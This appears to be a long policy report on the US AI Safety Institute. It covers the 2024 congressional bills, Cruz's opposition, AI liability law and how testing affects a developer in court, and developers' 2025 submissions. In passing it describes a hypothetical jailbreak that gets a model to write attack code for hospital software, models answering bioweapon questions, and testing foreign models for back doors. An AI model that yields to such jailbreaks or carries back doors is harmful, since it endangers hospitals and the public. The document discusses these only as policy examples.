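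2. It would give priority to security risks, including autonomous hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories.
3. Developers could volunteer their foundation models for testing.
4. The whole programme would end after seven years.

The bill specified no funding amount for any of this. It required NIST to reimburse the Energy Department for the use of the laboratories' computers and staff, unless officials waived the requirement.

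Any material that a company gave the US institute and deemed confidential would be exempt from public-records requests, and only the company and the institute could see it. The institute could release "aggregated, deidentified information". In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on large-scale risks from technology, accepted the public-records exemption because companies were sharing voluntarily. But it wanted an exception so that the US institute could warn agencies such as the Defense Department, and a definition of "deidentified" that would not stop the US institute from naming a model.

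Both points matter because the institute was then publishing reports on Claude and o1 by name, and had just begun to share work with defence and intelligence agencies through the TRAINS taskforce. If a company could classify test logs as its own confidential content, the bill might have made both activities harder than they were without a statute. A court or an agency lawyer could have read the clause more narrowly, since the testers produce the results themselves, but the ambiguity favoured the developers.

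### The House bill

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu led the House bill, which they introduced on 9 September with Lucas and Lofgren. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST, but it didn't mention the existing institute.

This bill allowed the center to evaluate AI capabilities directly and authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025, the same amount the US institute receives in 2026. The center would exist only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the section would expire after six years.

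| | S. 4178, committee version | H.R. 9497, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline to establish it | 90 days | none |
| Money | no sum | $10 million for one year |
| End date | none for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | six years |
| Testing | support for red-teaming, plus a separate voluntary programme | evaluations and benchmarks of AI capabilities |
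| Companies' information | confidential if the company deems it so | no agency may use it to regulate the company |
| New enforcement power | none | none |

The Future of Life Institute preferred the Senate's hiring provisions, which it read as allowing 30 staff until 2035, compared with 15 until 2029 under the House bill. These figures probably understate how large the institute would have been under either bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) describes the House provision as authority to hire people with critical expertise outside the normal process. NIST could still have hired others through the normal process if it had the money.

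The House bill's most contentious clause barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company's activity with information that the company had given NIST under the bill. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky" because testers might find a danger that called for urgent action, and officials would be unable to act on the finding.

Supporters could reply that without such a clause, companies would share less and testers would discover less. I think this reply is reasonable for internal documents that a company volunteers, but much weaker for what testers discover on their own. The bill's wording doesn't clearly separate the two, and it leaves open whether a regulator who obtained the same facts another way could use them. A company accused of ignoring a known danger would have had a strong incentive to argue that the regulator's case rested on what the company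 had told NIST.

The House bill contained one safeguard for the testers' independence. It would have required NIST to apply its scientific integrity policies to the center and let staff, companies and the public report violations anonymously. An employee told to alter a finding could have reported it, but the safeguard didn't require the center to publish the finding. Neither bill would clearly have stopped the White House from telling the institute to stop publishing, as it did in 2026. The Senate bill would at least have put the institute's name in statute and would have made it unlawful for a Commerce Secretary to close it.

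Safety groups backed the bills despite these gaps. In *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), the Center for AI Policy strongly endorsed the House bill on the day the committee approved it. The group wanted binding rules, but it presumably preferred a weak institute established by law to one that a president could abolish.

### Cruz and the July markup

The Senate committee had already pulled S. 4178 from a May markup, a meeting to amend and vote on bills, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). By the time the committee met on 31 July, Cruz had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda.

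One amendment from Cruz would have replaced the text of S. 4178 with a ten-year moratorium on regulation based on Biden's executive order and similar documents. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports that the committee voted 14 to 12 along party lines at the meeting to block an amendment that would have rescinded the order. Axios later wrote that no other senator had supported Cruz's moratorium amendment. These accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same amendment, but they may describe different ones, or Axios may have meant that nobody had co-sponsored Cruz's. The party-line vote suggests that hostility to Biden's order went well beyond Cruz, even among Republicans who liked the institute.

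Cruz objected to the bill mainly because he objected to Biden's order. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted him as saying that the bill took the authorities Biden had given NIST and codified "a radical AI Safety Institute". He objected that the order directed NIST to guide other agencies and private industry on standards "by which to regulate AI", and that NIST's guidance on generative AI treated the amplification of social biases as one of the technology's "extraordinary" risks.

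Cruz's objection about regulation had some basis. Both bills denied the institute new enforcement authority, but other agencies can write voluntary standards into binding rules, and courts can treat them as evidence of what a careful company would do. His objection about bias was less relevant to the institute's published tests, which mostly covered other subjects. In the reported remarks, he didn't argue that the government should stop testing models for dangerous capabilities.

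The committee accepted several of his other amendments and then approved S. 4178 by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). Transformer reported that one of these amendments would have required the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". A critic who spoke to IT Brew (2024) said the amendment would "destroy the bill", while the Future of Life Institute worried that it would restrict useful research at the US institute.

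Young also added a nonprofit foundation that could accept private donations to support NIST's work on measurement and standards. The Future of Life Institute warned that this could give donors undue influence, and that Congress might use the donations as an excuse to appropriate less. AI developers would have been obvious donors, and although the bill excluded money from foreign countries and entities of concern, its clause on gifts did not exclude money from the companies whose models NIST tested.

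Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed S. 4178 in the week of the markup, and Axios noted that technology companies "big and small" supported the institute. The bill also had sponsors in both parties and had passed its committee vote. In most years, though, few bills that clear a committee become law on their own. The sponsors needed either time on the Senate floor or a larger bill to attach it to.

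### The year-end defence bill

The House committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote on 11 September. The bill had three Republican and eight Democratic co-sponsors and went no further, according to the American Institute of Physics' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). In October the coalition asked the leaders of the two chambers to agree on a single text and pass it before the end of the year. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called the legislation "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" in that time.

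Trump won the election two weeks later. His platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, which gave supporters a new reason to hurry but also gave opponents a reason to wait. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Republicans were the most optimistic that a version of the bill would become law, and that it might pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act. Lawmakers try to attach other measures to this defence bill because Congress passes it every year.

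Attaching a bill in this way generally requires the agreement of senior members from both parties on the committee responsible for it. Cruz was the senior Republican on Senate Commerce and was about to become its chair, so he had a near-veto in December despite losing a committee vote in July.

Axios (2024) reported in December that a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz viewed bills like S. 4178 as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Young offered to call the institute "something else" and to edit the text to meet anyone's concerns, and said that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection. That was unfair to Cruz, who had explained his objections at length. But renaming the institute might have helped, since the next administration kept it under a new name.

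Negotiators released the final defence bill on 7 December, leaving out many AI bills, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). Congress passed it on 18 December. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) reports that its AI provisions dealt with defence agencies' own use of the technology. Also on 18 December, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, the Congressional Budget Office sent its estimate for the House bill, and the institutes published their findings on o1. S. 4178 and the House bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

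### What the companies spent

Signing a letter took a company's policy staff perhaps only a few hours, and it was politically safe in 2024 because the sitting administration had created the institute and the bills had sponsors from both parties. ITI and ARI did much of the organising.

Lobbying disclosures are the obvious place to look for more evidence. Federal law requires companies and lobbying firms to report quarterly on their lobbying of Congress and the executive branch. Each report lists the bills that lobbyists worked on, but does not divide total spending among them or state which side the company took.

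Suppose a developer reports $500,000 in lobbying for a quarter and lists S. 4178 with nine other subjects. It might have spent $400,000 on the institute or paid for a single phone call. The total is therefore only an upper limit on what it spent supporting the bill, and most of it may well have gone to lobbying on chips, copyright or government contracts. Support paid for through dues to a trade association like ITI is even harder to trace, because the association does the lobbying and its report doesn't show each member's share.

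We therefore can't put a reliable dollar figure on the campaign. A company that cared a lot about the institute might have refused to support some other measure Cruz wanted until he let the institute through, or criticised him publicly after the election, when he was about to chair the committee that handles much of its business. The press accounts of the bill's failure mention the industry's support but no such pressure. Companies may have pressed him privately without success.

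xAI, which hadn't signed, had perhaps the best access after the election. Axios expected its owner, Elon Musk, to have a strong influence on AI policy in the new administration. Developers with less access would have had to use their political influence to support an institute associated with Biden while trying to build a relationship with Trump.

### OpenAI and the California bill

OpenAI signed the first coalition letter only weeks before it wrote to California lawmakers in August with its concerns about SB 1047, which it opposed. An institute established by statute would have been a stronger federal alternative for OpenAI to cite than a memorandum.

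This makes preemption a plausible motive, but the bills would have done little to achieve it. H.R. 9497 contained no preemption clause, and neither did the section of S. 4178 that set up the institute. The House bill stated that it would not modify any existing requirement to report information to a state. California could still have passed and enforced SB 1047, apart from the limit on using what companies had told NIST. The coalition letters don't mention state laws either. A company that mainly wanted to block state laws would presumably have asked for more, although it might have seen a federal institute as a first step.

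The timing also weakens the idea that SB 1047 was the main reason. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed the second letter three weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Google and Anthropic signed it too, although they had taken different positions on the bill.

The veto didn't end the threat of state laws, and a developer that expected California to try again would still have wanted a federal alternative. But in 2024 nobody offered the companies preemption without an institute, or an institute with only a federal floor. Their response to either offer would have shown much more about what they wanted than two letters they could sign with almost no downside.

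## 2024 to 2026: does testing protect a developer in court?

The 2024 bills in Congress would have given little protection to a developer facing a lawsuit. H.R. 9497 would have limited how government agencies could use what companies told NIST, but it wouldn't have stopped an injured person from suing for damages. Developers that hoped government testing would help them in court had to rely on existing law or persuade a legislature to change it.

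### How an injured person would sue

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital can sue the criminals, but it may never find them, so its lawyers will consider suing the developer. They would probably make two claims.

The hospital could sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its losses. It could also bring a product liability claim, which focuses more on the product than on its maker's conduct. There it could argue that a safer design was feasible, or that the developer failed to warn customers about a danger. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle much of that question for AI. It would let people sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express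 warranty, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a post by the law firm Leake & Andersson.

Both claims face obstacles. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that few precedents define who pays for the damage an AI agent causes, or how careful a developer has to be. A model's behaviour also depends partly on its user. In the hospital's case the user was a criminal, so the developer would argue that the crime was the real cause of the harm. The usual reply is that a foreseeable crime doesn't excuse a careless company. A government test could matter a lot here because it may show both what the developer could foresee and how careful it was.

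### A test as evidence of care

In American courts, compliance with a safety regulation is generally evidence of reasonable care, but it is rarely a full defence. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, explains that a company that followed the rules can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. Regulations usually set a minimum, and the regulator may not have thought of the danger in question.

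Some states give companies more protection than this. Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met mandatory federal safety standards for the risk that caused the injury. It applies a similar presumption if a federal agency approved the product for sale after fully considering its risks and benefits. The injured person can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that the standards were inadequate.

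A voluntary test by the US institute satisfies neither condition, because the institute sets no mandatory standard and approves nothing. A developer could still tell a jury that it gave its model to government experts when no law required it to, which is decent evidence of a careful attitude, but the plaintiff would then read out the disclaimer that opens the institutes' 2024 reports.

A test's value in court also depends on what it measures. In a lawsuit over a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself, a good score on hacking challenges would not show that the developer had tried to prevent that harm.

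### When the testers find a weakness

Government testers can also produce evidence against a developer. Suppose a developer submits a model in March and plans to release it in April. The testers find that one jailbreak gets the model to write working attack code for hospital software in 30 of 100 attempts, and they tell the company privately. A fix would take a week and cost $50 million in delayed sales. In June, criminals use a similar jailbreak and cause $1 billion of damage to hospitals.

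**The company fixed the problem first.** It delayed the release by a week, and when the testers tried again, the jailbreak worked in 2 of 100 attempts. The criminals found a new variant. The company can show the jury the report, the fix, the second test and the $50 million it gave up. The hospitals can answer that 2% is not very low, since an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has roughly an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. But the company has a good case, and a better one than it would have had without the test.

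**The company released on schedule.** The hospitals' lawyers obtain the testers' report through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The company can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In many states, a jury can also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that consciously disregarded a serious danger.

A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, helps to show why the report matters so much. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if

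B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that before the test a careful developer would have put the chance of the $1 billion loss at 1%. The expected loss is then $10 million, and skipping a $50 million precaution looks defensible. After the test, the estimate rises to 10%, so the expected loss is $100 million and skipping the same precaution looks negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody could estimate these probabilities precisely, but the example shows how a test can raise the standard that the company has to meet.

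I think a developer would usually be wrong to refuse government testing for fear of the evidence it creates, although a cautious lawyer might advise that. Courts consider what a developer should have known as well as what it did know, so a company that avoided tests its rivals accepted could look careless for that reason alone. Frontier developers also test their own models, which creates similar evidence. The main extra risk of a government test is that the company can't control what the testers write, whereas its lawyers can sometimes keep internal findings confidential.

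On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and didn't implement reasonable safeguards. A report from the US institute on a model's hacking skills would be strong evidence of that knowledge. Refusing the test would not reliably protect a developer, since "had reason to know" covers some companies that chose not to look.

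### What full protection costs medical-device makers

American law does sometimes protect a product because the government examined it. Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show what that takes.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a failed pacemaker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it through a quicker route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These reviews took about 20 hours on average. The Supreme Court let her suit go ahead, largely because the FDA had checked the device for equivalence rather than safety.

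*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was opening a patient's artery. The catheter had full premarket approval, a review that took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average. The agency grants this approval only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the maker then needs permission for design changes that affect safety. The Court held that approval imposed federal requirements specific to the catheter. Congress had barred states from adding different requirements, so the patient's state-law claims failed. Patients can still sue under state law when a maker breaks the FDA's own requirements.

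Testing by the US institute gives a developer much less protection in court than clearance through the quicker FDA route gives a device maker. A maker needs that clearance to sell a device through the route, while a developer can release a model that is untested or did badly in its tests. Congress also hasn't passed a law that displaces state injury claims over AI models.

Congress could pass one, and could give protection like *Riegel*'s to models that a federal institute approved. But an institute that approves models must also be able to refuse them, so companies would have to accept its power to stop a release, which neither coalition letter asked for. A developer that expected a few enormous lawsuits might agree to this in return for protection. Most developers would presumably prefer protection in exchange for a lighter obligation, which bills in California and Illinois proposed.

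### SB 1047 and Anthropic's comments

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, contained no safe harbor. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

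The bill required courts to weigh several factors, none of them conclusive, in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. These included the quality of its safety protocol and whether the developer had followed it. Developers also had to consider guidance from the US institute and NIST. A government test could therefore have helped a developer in court, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a favorable ruling.

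Anthropic had argued for part of this approach. In a July 2024 letter, it asked California legislators to reduce enforcement before any harm occurred and to rely on liability afterwards as a deterrent. Developers would write their own protocols, and the quality of those protocols would help decide whether they were liable for a catastrophe. After legislators adopted some of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

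This position would suit a company that believed its protocol was better than its rivals'. But the position still left Anthropic open to large claims, and the company didn't ask for immunity in return for being tested.

### SB 813: from a defence to a piece of evidence

In 2025 the California senator Jerry McNerney proposed something much more generous. His bill, SB 813, would have let the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a defendant who proved it would have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage except one of intentional misconduct.

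The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, described the bill's protection as near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

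McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This was a large concession, because a plaintiff in a negligence case generally has to prove carelessness anyway. The committee approved the bill with this change 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

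Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating independent auditors, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is close to the rule that courts already applied. When the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original bill, they argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards.

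| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | create a presumption of reasonable care, which the plaintiff could rebut |
| September 2026 (signed) | count as evidence, with no fixed weight |

None of these versions protected a developer for submitting to the US institute's tests. The certifiers would have been private bodies, and the sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one. NIST's guidance could still have an indirect effect, because the agency must consider standards and best practices from government bodies when it decides who qualifies as an auditor.

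The committee's list of supporters consists of Fathom and 21 individuals, and includes no frontier developers. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill while it still offered the full defence. They complained about vague terms and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. This is only indirect evidence of what any one developer wanted, but it suggests that business groups wouldn't accept just any certifier in exchange for immunity.

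### Illinois: protection for signing an agreement

The closest link between a liability shield and government testing was in an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

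The shield had two basic conditions. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model. A developer that had produced a similar protocol could instead meet the publication requirements by signing an agreement with a federal agency. That agreement had to:

- give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation;
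- support the evaluation of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- allow the government to release information about its evaluations of publicly released models.

These terms closely resemble the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in 2024. They are also easy to meet, because a developer would qualify by signing an agreement, whatever the testers found. In the earlier hypothetical, a company that ignored the testers' warning would lose the shield only if the hospitals proved recklessness, and it would have to submit its next model only if the agreement required it. The government had to be allowed to publish findings but didn't have to publish any, so the White House's June 2026 instruction to stop publishing probably wouldn't have affected a developer's protection.

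The threshold would also have given developers the most protection from lawsuits over the worst disasters. If a model helped someone injure 99 people with a chemical weapon and did less than $1 billion of damage, ordinary negligence law would have applied. If it helped injure 100, the victims would have had to prove at least recklessness.

A developer could qualify for the shield through an agreement with any federal agency, not only the US institute. It could also qualify by agreeing to the safety and security requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed in 2025. These three developers could therefore have used the shield even if Congress had closed the US institute.

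Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which included liability for some harms to children. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quoted two law professors who thought that SB 3444 required very little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the defendant's state of mind, so victims don't usually have to prove intent or recklessness. The risk that a single catastrophe could bankrupt a developer might deter useful work, but this supports a cap on damages or compulsory insurance at least as much as it supports near-immunity.

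OpenAI told Wired in April that it supported SB 3444's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. In May its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), she said that OpenAI had backed the bill for its wider approach to safety and had said nothing about the safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill that safety groups supported.

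It is hard to know how much OpenAI wanted the liability shield. The shield was the main thing the bill gave developers, and OpenAI had months to object if it disliked it. But if OpenAI had been determined to get the shield, it probably wouldn't have disowned it after a few weeks of criticism. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

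### Would a developer defend an institute for this?

By October 2026, policymakers in Washington were moving further from a safe harbor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reported. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, such as the hospital in the example, to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but President Trump could veto the bill.

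This makes protection more valuable to developers, but not necessarily protection through government testing, since they can get some by contract. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term shifts costs between the provider and its customer, but it doesn't bind a third party like the hospital, which never agreed to it. The developer is still exposed to the claims it probably fears most.

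Congress could also protect developers in other ways. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would use private auditors to review frontier developers' work, and OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House combined voluntary federal testing with relief from state rules. Only the OpenAI proposal and SB 3444 would give developers a legal reason to want federal testing, and neither had become law by December 2026.

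Liability is therefore a weak reason for developers to defend the US institute today. A test may help a careful company in front of a jury, but a respected private tester could provide much of the same benefit. A careless company is better off legally without a government record of what it knew. A statute that protected only developers tested by the institute would probably make most of them committed supporters of its existence and funding, though it might not make them support its independence. Developers would have little reason to care whether the tests were any good if protection depended on signing, as in Illinois, and a strong reason to press for lenient tests if it depended on the results.

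## 2025: the institute under threat, and who spoke for it

After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the US institute's survival depended on the new administration. The developers had praised the institute while the White House supported it, and now they had to decide whether to continue. Congress and the White House also began to consider barring states from regulating AI, which some developers strongly wanted.

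### January to March: departures and dismissals

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. That month Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. News reports then said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, most of them recent hires. The institute was little more than a year old, so the cuts would probably have hurt it more than NIST's older laboratories. In March, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described the institute as "currently being gutted". The threat was real, but this description proved too pessimistic, because the institute kept working.

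The developers made no obvious public protest when the reports of dismissals appeared, though they or their trade associations may have lobbied in private. They had a natural occasion to speak a few weeks later, because on 6 February the White House had asked the public for proposals for an AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March. It received 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the government's archive of them.

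### What five developers asked for

The five largest developers that had signed a coalition letter in 2024 all sent submissions, but only Anthropic plainly asked the new administration to keep the institute.

| | The US institute | Government testing | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6 March | preserve it and build on its agreements | more staff, classified computing, new national security tests | no request in its section on testing |
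| OpenAI, 13 March | "perhaps" reimagine it | voluntary, partly on secure federal premises | relief for companies that take part |
| Google, 13 March | not named | voluntary, led by the Commerce Department and NIST | preempt those on frontier models |
| Microsoft | absent from press summaries, which mention support for NIST | absent from press summaries | absent from press summaries |
| Meta | absent from press summaries | absent from press summaries | warned against fragmented state rules |

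Anthropic (2025) made "Preserve the AI Safety Institute" the first of four recommendations on testing. It also asked for a federal team with expertise in both AI and national security, and for the classified computers that thorough tests would need. These requests cover the institute's existence and some of its resources but not its independence, because Anthropic did not ask for a guarantee that testers could publish their findings.

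Anthropic wrote to the White House almost entirely about national security, which was sensible given the audience. It said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed this. It also reported that R1, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the questions were clearly malicious. The R1 finding suited Anthropic commercially, but the company also volunteered a bad finding about its own product to support the case for testing.

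**Google** proposed that the Commerce Department and NIST lead on voluntary evaluations. It didn't name the institute, perhaps to avoid the word "safety", though officials would probably have understood the request to include it. But the administration could have closed the institute and given its work to another NIST office without going against Google's request.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also gives a commercial reason for wanting government tests. Google proposed "test once, run everywhere", under which a developer's home government would test its most sensitive models and other countries would accept the result. If the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union each wanted to test new models for biological risks before release, a developer selling in all four would have to give four sets of officials access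 to an unreleased product and wait for the slowest of them. Under Google's proposal, it would go through one test, at home.

This is the only self-interested motive that should make a developer care about the testers' independence. Foreign officials have little reason to accept an American result if they think the White House can suppress a bad one. Google didn't draw that conclusion or propose anything to protect the testers from political pressure.

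**Microsoft and Meta** appear to have focused on other issues. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that a summary of Microsoft's submission supported NIST and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data. Platformer found that Meta used most of its submission to defend "open source" AI, meaning models anyone can download, and never used the word "safety". Neither account mentions the institute, nor does the summary of both submissions in PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. These short accounts could easily have left out a sentence of support for the institute, but they probably would not have left out a central request.

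All five companies, along with Amazon, also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that develops safety practices. In its own submission, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked the government to support programmes for voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after release, and to build testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. It recommended NIST and the national laboratories for the work and urged closer coordination with the British institute, but it did not name the American one.

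The forum may have thought that a White House hostile to Biden's institute would accept the testing more readily without its name attached, or its members may not have minded which office did the testing. Either way, the companies' joint request gave the administration no reason to keep that office, with its staff and existing agreements.

The clearest other requests to keep the institute came from nonprofits. ARI (2025), the advocacy group that had helped lead the 2024 letters, asked the administration to "empower" it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted full funding for it, according to *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025). TechTarget reported that another think tank wanted the government to preserve the institute but refocus it on standards.

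### OpenAI's proposed exchange

OpenAI's first proposal, under the heading "Preemption", was for companies to give the government knowledge and access in return for relief from state AI laws. Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described such exchanges as a tradition. The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement with the White House's AI adviser, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government.

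The government would get:

- information about risks and useful capabilities from large companies and start-ups, with testing facilities on secure federal premises;
- comparisons between American and foreign models, including checks of foreign models for back doors, meaning hidden ways to control or exploit them;
- a coordinating role in technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them against national security risks.

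The companies would get:

- tools and classified intelligence about threats;
- easier routes to government contracts, including national security work;
- strong protection for the information they shared, and fewer barriers to their own work on national security;
- liability protections, including preemption of state regulations on "frontier model security", with California's SB 1047 as the example.

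A footnote acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress. In an interview that Insurance Journal (2025) published the same day, Lehane again suggested the institute as the main point of contact between the government and the companies.

It is not entirely clear how much relief from state laws OpenAI wanted. Lehane complained of 781 AI-related state bills, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) warned that federal preemption could eliminate them all instantly. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes and biased software, while OpenAI's specific request concerned only frontier model security, so most of them would have survived under that wording. But Lehane also asked for a guarantee that state laws would not undermine America's lead in AI, which a lawmaker could read much more broadly.

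OpenAI's proposal would give liability protections only to participating companies, which is its most important detail for the institute. Preemption usually removes a state rule for every company, whether or not it cooperates with the government. Under OpenAI's version, a developer would have to work with the institute first, so every developer that feared state laws would have a lasting reason to keep the institute open. Nothing in the proposal made the protection depend on how a model performed, which was also true of Illinois's SB 3444 a year later.

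A voluntary institute doesn't displace any state law by itself. Its value to a company that wants preemption is political, because some members of Congress won't remove state rules and leave nothing in their place. We can write that value as

(p₁ − p₀) × V,

where V is what the company would save each year by escaping state rules, p₁ is the chance that Congress passes preemption with an institute attached, and p₀ is the chance that Congress passes it alone. Suppose V is $200 million, p₁ is 30% and p₀ is 10%. The institute is then worth $40 million a year to the company, four times the institute's own $10 million. If the chance of getting preemption alone also rises to 30%, the institute is worth nothing to the company as a bargaining chip.

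This is a simplification, since a company may value the institute for several reasons, but it leads to a prediction. A company that wants an institute only for preemption should lose interest when Congress offers preemption without one, and regain interest when that offer fails. Both things happened in 2025.

### A new name and familiar tasks

When Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name on 3 June, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fit the institute poorly, because it had never had the power to limit anyone.

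The renamed institute kept much of its earlier work. The Commerce Department kept the voluntary agreements and made the institute industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It told the institute to focus its evaluations on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which the institute had already been testing. It also told the institute to look for back doors and malign influence in foreign models, and to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

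Much of this resembles what OpenAI and Google had requested in March. That is only weak evidence that the two companies caused it, because Anthropic and ARI had also asked for tests of foreign models, and the administration had its own reasons for wanting them. OpenAI got something close to its front door, but no relief from state laws. The institute therefore survived without the bargain, mainly because Lutnick found a use for it.

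In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which gave the institute more to do. Its tasks included:

- evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers;
- assessing the models of foreign adversaries, including possible back doors;
- studying Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions, and publishing evaluations where appropriate;
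- helping to prepare guidance so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations.

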